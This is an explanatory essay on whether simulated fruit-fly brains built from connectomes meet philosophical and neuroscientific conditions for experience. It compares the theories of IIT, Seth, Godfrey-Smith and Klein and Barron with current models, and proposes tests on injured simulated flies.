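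Godfrey-Smith replies that the computer would represent a rhythm without having one. He thinks a machine with real rhythms would need a different kind of hardware from any he knows of, with something like cell membranes in its parts, whose sizes and shapes would affect the rhythms. An ordinary neuromorphic chip might therefore meet IIT's requirements for experience but not his.

He doesn't think that two systems could do exactly the same things internally and differ in experience merely because of their materials. This makes his position harder to defend, because he has to say what the calculated rhythm fails to do. He could answer that a real rhythm acts on many cells at once, while a processor calculates a separate number for each cell and stores it. But he would then need to explain why that difference matters to experience, and IIT's supporters face the same problem.

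### Would simulated hunger be enough?

Suppose a programmer gives a virtual fly an energy reserve of 100 units. The reserve falls by one unit a second and rises by ten with each drink of sugar, and the simulation ends if the reserve reaches zero. As the reserve falls, the fly's sugar-sensing neurons respond more strongly. This fly would have something like a need that affects its choices, as Klein and Barron's theory requires.

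A simulated energy reserve wouldn't satisfy Seth, because the computer has as much electricity when the reserve is at 5 as when it is at 95, and changing one line of code would make the fly immortal. A robot body that had to find a charger would create a real shortage, since the simulated brain would stop when the battery ran out, but a car also stops when it runs out of fuel. Unlike a living fly, which uses food to rebuild the cells it needs to find more, the robot would not use its battery's energy to repair itself.

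Experience doesn't seem to require danger. A hospital patient who depends on machines for food and oxygen may be quite safe and still be conscious. People can also feel hungrier without being any shorter of energy, as happens after an injection of the hormone ghrelin. A functionalist can conclude that experience depends on the signal and its effects, both of which a program can copy. Seth could answer that the cells of the patient and of the person given ghrelin are still maintaining themselves. These cases therefore count against the view that experience requires real danger or a real shortage, but not against the view that it requires metabolism.

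The views also disagree about which improvements to a simulated fly would help:

| View | Faithful emulation on a standard computer | Same circuit in brain-like chips | Those chips in a robot that must recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | No fly-like experience | Possible, if the physical circuit has the right structure | The battery makes no difference |
| Godfrey-Smith's rhythms | Lacks real rhythms | Needs hardware that produces them | The battery makes no difference |
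| Seth's view | Unlikely to have experience | More plausible if the chips are more like a brain | Somewhat more lifelike, but still doesn't maintain itself |

Evidence could count against some biological views more than others, depending on what life is supposed to contribute to consciousness. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* divides such views into two kinds and finds neither entirely compelling. According to the first, computers can't achieve some broad functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. An emulated fly on an ordinary computer that learned, slept, attended and chose as flexibly as a living one would be strong evidence against that view for flies. It would be no evidence against the view that metabolism adds only the feeling, because on that view the emulation would behave in exactly the same way.

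Tononi and Koch's proposal to connect a chip to a human brain could weaken even that position somewhat. If a chip with no metabolism gave someone a new kind of experience, such as an extra colour, not every part of the physical basis of experience would have to be alive. A biological naturalist could still say that the living neurons around the chip produced the new colour and the chip only sent them signals.

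## Do present simulations meet the proposed conditions for insect experience?

The models run on ordinary computers, so anyone who thinks experience requires metabolism, or a machine that forms a single physical whole, can answer no without examining them. Functionalists have to look at what the programs do. Klein and Barron's theory is the easiest to check because it assigns a function to each part of the insect brain. To meet its conditions, a simulated fly would have to track its position in its surroundings, register its needs, remember the value of things, and combine all of this to choose its next action.

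### The central complex in a whole-nervous-system run

Minnick and colleagues included the central complex, which tracks the fly's heading, in their simulation of the female map, BANC. They measured how strongly each part of the simulated nervous system influences the others. They divided the network into 24 regions and, one region at a time, stimulated every neuron in the region 40 times a second for three seconds with no other input. Of the 552 possible effects of one region on another, 139 appeared.

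Stimulating the fan-shaped body strongly activated the noduli, another part of the central complex. But stimulating the noduli, the protocerebral bridge or the rest of the central complex had no effect on any other region. Inhibitory neurons make between 71% and 100% of the synapses from these areas onto other regions. Those neurons can only reduce activity, and the network has none at rest.

The experiment shows that moderate activity in these areas, by itself, does nothing to the rest of the model. It doesn't show that the wiring lacks a compass. A living fly's heading corresponds to which part of a ring of neurons is active, so stimulating all the neurons equally gives no heading. The researchers also recorded each region's average activity, which would be much the same whichever way a compass pointed.

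Stronger stimulation of one cell type did affect the leg motor neurons. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* describes how, in living flies, neurons called PFL3 help to turn the heading signal into a command to steer towards a goal. Minnick and colleagues made the PFL3 neurons on one side fire 259 times a second, more than six times the rate in the regional test. The leg motor neurons on that side became more active than those on the other. PFL1 neurons, which served as a control, never affected the nerve cord.

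So the wiring contains a working route from the central complex to the legs. But the experimenters supplied the command, and the simulated fly never had to compare its heading with a goal direction. As with DNa02, the command would turn the simulated body the wrong way.

No simulation of a whole fly brain seems to track the fly's heading yet. Minnick and colleagues don't report a heading signal, and a rule outside the network turned their simulated fly towards smells. The main functions that Muñoz Arias attributes to the wiring don't include a heading signal either.

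Muñoz Arias tested a simulated fly with all its senses working at once. The fly walked, searched for food, and encountered a rotating drum, an approaching disc and a touch on the antenna. With the male map, the disc triggered a take-off signal in all 20 runs. The drum also triggered one in 18 of the 20, although living flies normally turn to follow a rotating scene. The simulated fly still didn't steer towards the smell of food. These results provide little evidence that the network combined its senses into a single picture of the fly's situation.

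### Models of the compass alone

Much smaller models do reproduce the heading signal. In *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, Kakaria and de Bivort (2017) simulated only the neurons that link the protocerebral bridge with the ellipsoid body, the ring-shaped part of the central complex. They inferred the connections from light-microscope images, assuming that one neuron connected to another wherever its output branches shared a compartment with the other's input branches. They treated neurons with matching branches as one, which left 60 neurons in the model.

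In this model, active neurons excite their neighbours on the ring and suppress the rest through a set of inhibitory neurons, leaving a single bump of activity. When a simulated landmark appeared, the bump moved to its position and then tracked it. With two landmarks, the bump settled on one and occasionally jumped to the other. It persisted in darkness, though it sometimes shifted by itself. Seelig and Jayaraman had seen the same behaviour in living flies.

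Kakaria and de Bivort's model neuron has the same resting voltage, threshold and membrane response time as the one in Shiu's brain model, so a neuron this simple is good enough for a compass. The important differences are that Kakaria and de Bivort chose the synapse strengths by hand, one for each class of connection, and gave the ring a background input of about five spikes a second. Shiu's model uses the same strength for every synapse and has no background activity, and Minnick's team kept both of Shiu's settings for the regional test.

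*From Synapses to Dynamics*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, starts from a real connectome of the heading circuit, which is much less symmetrical than an ideal ring. A learning procedure estimates the properties missing from the connectome for each cell type rather than each neuron. The resulting network holds a heading and updates it accurately as the simulated fly turns at different speeds. In *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, a spiking model of the compass receives natural images through simulated visual neurons that respond to much the same parts of the scene as a fly's do.

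The real wiring seems to help. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tested a 155-neuron compass from FlyWire against versions in which neurons swapped partners only with close neighbours, leaving about half of the connections unchanged. The real circuit maintained a heading better under every plausible setting of the unmeasured properties. It also updated the heading better under 56% or 92% of the settings, depending on the kind of swap, and worse under at most 4%.

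An earlier study by Md Ali Ashraf Yad found weaker evidence of an advantage. The real wiring held a heading better than 24 of 30 shuffled networks that kept each neuron's number of connections. That result could easily arise by chance. Yad also trained every network, though, and training can make up for poor wiring.

### How easily the compass breaks

Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, show why it is difficult to put the properties of a trained compass into a simulation of the whole brain. They trained networks with the wiring of four flies to hold a heading. The successful networks were off by only 0.3 to 1.6 degrees after 40 time steps, but changing the strength of every connection by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

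A simplified calculation shows why such small changes matter. Suppose a network's activity tends to settle at certain headings, and the fly's true heading is 20 degrees from the nearest of them. If each update multiplies that gap by $m$, then after $n$ updates the error is

$$20^\circ \times (1 - m^n)$$

After 20 updates, the error is 0.8 degrees with $m = 0.998$ and 9 degrees with $m = 0.97$. A network can remember every heading equally well only if $m$ is almost exactly 1, and a small change in the weights is enough to move $m$ away from 1.

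This doesn't contradict Kakaria and de Bivort, who got a bump with many different settings, because producing a bump is much easier than keeping it at exactly the right angle. A fly may not need such accuracy. Yad and Nabila analysed recordings showing that a living fly's compass drifts gradually in darkness, so a model that drifts a little may be more realistic than one that is nearly perfect until it fails.

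The trained properties also didn't transfer from one map to another. When Yad and Nabila moved them to a different fly's wiring, the typical error was 82 to 92 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. The networks did badly too on a second version of the same fly's map that included more of the weak connections. Training with noise made the networks less fragile but also less accurate. At the highest noise level, the error was about 21 degrees on the wiring they were trained on, and it hardly changed when all the weights fell by 5%.

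So researchers who want a working compass in a whole-brain simulation will probably have to tune it there, where it also receives signals from the rest of the brain. This may be possible, since all four maps could support a compass after training. But even a perfect compass would perform only one of the functions on Klein and Barron's list.

### Values and needs

The mushroom body is the best-developed of the other parts. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, it assigns a value to a smell, and training can make that value negative. But the program treats the mushroom body's output as a single number, the valence, while Klein and Barron require an animal to compare actions according to several separate needs. On this point the program resembles their description of the worm, which they exclude from having experience.

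The network may contain more information than the program reads from it, but it also contains known mistakes. For example, the transmitter classifier wrongly labelled the APL neurons, which normally quiet the Kenyon cells, as excitatory. Correcting this lowered the share of simulated Kenyon cells that respond to a smell from 68% to 42%, which is still far above the share in a living fly.

In this model, the program weakens synapses during punishment, and they never recover or rise above their starting strength. The simulated fly can therefore learn to avoid a smell, but it can't forget the lesson or learn to like something new. The program also supplies the punishment signal, whereas in a living fly the mushroom body's output influences the dopamine neurons that send it.

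Needs are almost entirely absent from present simulations. In its account of the March fly, Eon Systems lists hunger, fullness, arousal, mating, egg-laying and recent experience among the things that change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus, but its own model largely omits them. Using the male map, Muñoz Arias found that a simulated fly's response to a touch on the antenna depended on what it was already doing. The touch made a resting fly back away, stopped a fly that was walking under a moderate command, and only slowed one under a strong command. But the experimenter set the walking command, and nothing inside the fly made walking more or less urgent.

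Without neuromodulation, hunger has no obvious way to spread through the network. Minnick and colleagues treat dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary excitatory transmitters, so a spike from a neuron that releases one of them only excites its targets briefly, with the effect fading within milliseconds. *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, describes such a simulation as a twin of the wiring "in a single state", not of the living brain.

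### Rest, sleep and injury

Many of the processes that theories propose as conditions for experience depend on ongoing activity, though not every theory lists such activity as a condition itself. A network that is silent between stimuli can't maintain a heading or weigh competing needs during that time. If experience requires neurons to be active, a model like Shiu's could have it only during stimulation and briefly afterwards.

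Minnick and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, making every neuron fire at random, but this interfered with the signals. In the silent network, visual neurons that detect approaching objects made the giant fibre fire about 45 times a second. With a background input of two spikes a second to every neuron, the effect fell to about 25, and with ten it fell to 5. At 20 spikes a second, only the grooming command still worked. A living brain's activity isn't uniform noise, so a better test, which Minnick's team suggests, would copy the pattern of activity that researchers have recorded across the brains of walking flies.

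The simulations also don't sleep. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* notes that circuits in the central complex help control sleep, so the maps probably contain part of the circuitry for it. But a simulated brain that falls silent when its input stops isn't asleep, because no need for sleep builds up while it is active or eases while it is quiet.

Birch proposes that a neural organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown from human stem cells, should count as a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. He didn't write this rule for insects, but it suggests checking whether a simulated fly has a system that controls its own arousal, which a timer that switched off the fly's senses every night wouldn't be.

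The models also lack any lasting response to injury. When Minnick and colleagues removed 20% of the neurons at random, the simulated flies still reached an average of 2.5 out of three targets, but they reached none when the 1% of neurons with the most synapses were removed. In both cases, the remaining neurons kept following the same rules. After a real fly loses a leg, its nervous system changes over several days and becomes more sensitive to heat.

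The table sets the living fly beside the best model for each condition.

| Condition | Living fly | Best present model |
|---|---|---|
| Heading signal | Follows turns and persists when the fly stops | Works in models of the compass alone |
| Steering towards a goal | PFL3 neurons help turn heading into a command | PFL3 affects the legs if experimenters stimulate it |
| Learned values | The fly's own dopamine neurons signal punishment | Minnick and colleagues' fly learns to avoid a smell, but the program signals punishment |
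| Hunger and other needs | Change the response to the same stimulus | Largely missing |
| Neuromodulation | Changes how whole circuits respond | Some modulators act as brief excitation |
| Spontaneous activity | Patterned activity across the brain | None, or random input to every neuron |
| Sleep | At least two kinds | Missing |
| Lasting response to injury | Greater sensitivity to heat for weeks | Missing |

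The rows come from different programs, so no single simulated fly has everything in the right-hand column. Someone could join a simulated compass to a mushroom body and add a number for hunger, and on the coarsest kind of functionalism that might be enough for experience. On Klein and Barron's theory, the parts would also have to combine their information as they do in a brain.

### When do behavioural markers carry over?

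A simulated fly might one day behave as though it were in pain. Birch argues that people should take such evidence from a neuron-by-neuron emulation "at face value", giving it the same weight as in the living animal. He is much more suspicious of language models, because they learn from text full of descriptions of feelings and can produce convincing ones whether or not they feel anything. A fly has no information about what people find convincing, so a faithful copy of its neurons would have none either.

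Designers do have that information, so the gaming problem returns. Birch gives the example of robotic patients used to train doctors at Imperial College London. When a doctor presses on one, its face takes on a pained expression, but only because programmers linked that expression to pressure.

Present simulated flies combine copied neurons with parts that people designed or trained to look like a fly. Flybody's walking network, for example, learned from films of healthy flies. If it had learned from films of limping flies, the virtual fly would have limped with any brain attached. If the designed or trained parts would produce a marker of experience with any brain, that marker is equally likely whether or not the fly feels anything, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the fly does.

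Hand-written rules, which include the equation for each simulated neuron, don't spoil the evidence if they describe how a part of the fly works and leave the behaviour to follow from that. The learning rule in Minnick and colleagues' model is a fairly good example, since it weakens recently active synapses during reinforcement and doesn't specify avoidance. The rule that turns the fly away when the valence is negative is a bad one, because it specifies the behaviour that an observer would count as avoidance.

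Some of the eight criteria for sentience also need changing before they are applied to software. The first three concern anatomy, which a sufficiently complete map records, so a stored map would count as "substantial evidence" of sentience even if nobody ran it. For an emulation, these criteria must require that signals from the nociceptors reach the regions that combine information and change what those regions do.

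Birch's advice applies to copies that reproduce what every neuron does, and no simulated fly comes close to that. Present models produce some behaviour from their wiring, such as extending the proboscis in response to sugar or resisting a push on the leg. This behaviour would be weak evidence of sentience even in a living fly, so none of the models is a sentience candidate on behavioural evidence.

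### Testing an injured simulated fly

Injury would make a good test because researchers know what happens in living flies, and no programmer has to build the response into the simulated body. Researchers could already run part of this test by deleting 40% of the inhibitory neurons in one part of a simulated nerve cord, about the loss that Khuong and colleagues found after amputation, and checking whether weaker signals from the heat sensors now triggered escape. Deleting equal numbers of other neurons would serve as a control.

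A positive result would support the proposed mechanism but wouldn't be a marker of feeling, because the researcher would have made the change by hand. For that, the model would need general rules for how neurons weaken, strengthen or die when their input changes, taken from experiments on living flies and fixed in advance. The researcher would then cut the sensory neurons of one leg and let the simulation run. Three results would matter:

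- **Untrained:** The fly becomes more sensitive to heat even though nobody trained its brain or its interface on injured flies. The effect disappears when the researcher shuffles the wiring but keeps the same interface.
- **Lasting:** The change appears after a delay and remains when the damaged neurons are no longer sending signals. It mustn't come from runaway activity like that in Minnick and colleagues' uncorrected smell circuits.
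- **State-dependent:** Hunger, sleep or a more urgent threat changes how strongly the fly responds. Because hunger acts through the brain in living flies, cutting the simulated neck should remove its effect.

The researcher would also have to separate the nervous system's response from the body's mechanics, since a fly with five legs may walk differently just because it is unbalanced. One version of the test would remove the leg but leave its neurons sending normal signals, and another would keep the leg but stop those signals.

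Computing time is a practical obstacle because living flies take several days to become more sensitive. At flybody's speed on one processor core, simulating a week of continuous walking would take seven weeks for the body alone. The program could leave out the body between tests, but the neurons would then not receive the signals that movement normally produces.

A harder test would check whether the injured fly wants relief. The researcher could give it two chambers and, in one of them, weaken the signals from its damaged nerves, as a local anaesthetic would. If the fly later returned to that chamber when the signals were at full strength in both, and uninjured flies didn't, it would have learned where the relief was. Living flies should take this test first. Otherwise, if the simulated fly failed, nobody would know whether the simulation was inaccurate or living flies fail too.

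Similar tests could check Klein and Barron's conditions. A researcher could turn the simulated fly in the dark, see whether the bump of activity follows, and then silence the inhibitory Δ7 neurons. Silencing these neurons increased the error in all 31 trained compass networks in which Yad and Nabila tried it. To test how the fly compares its needs, the researcher could offer it the bee's choice between a rich but dangerous patch of food, a poor but safe patch, and one in between, and see whether it ever picks the one in between.

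### Sandberg's rule

Anders Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Bostrom, later proposed that while nobody knows whether emulations feel anything, people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get the same protection as a living one. He proposed this as a precaution, because being considerate to a program that feels nothing usually requires little sacrifice, while mistreating one that can suffer may do serious harm.

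The rule literally covers emulations, and present simulated flies are at best rough emulations of some of the fly's circuits. If the rule covered anything with part of an animal's wiring, it would include the 60-neuron compass, which hardly anyone thinks can suffer. But the word "emulation" is too vague to settle whether the rule covers present simulated flies, since people already use it for models that omit most of what neurons do.

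The rule makes more sense when applied to one mental property at a time. A program can inherit a property from the fly only if it contains a counterpart of whatever produces that property in the fly. Eon's fly has nothing that corresponds to hunger, so there is no reason to fear that it is starving. Minnick's fly has a signal that distinguishes good smells from bad ones, but no working compass or needs for that signal to combine with. That isn't enough for experience on Klein and Barron's theory, though it might be on a more permissive theory.

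The rule therefore doesn't yet require anyone to treat these programs like living flies. That could change quickly, because Minnick and colleagues designed their tests so that other researchers can add one missing feature at a time and measure the difference. If someone adds needs, neuromodulation and a working compass to the same network, the rule would require the same precautions for cutting its leg nerves as for cutting a living fly's.
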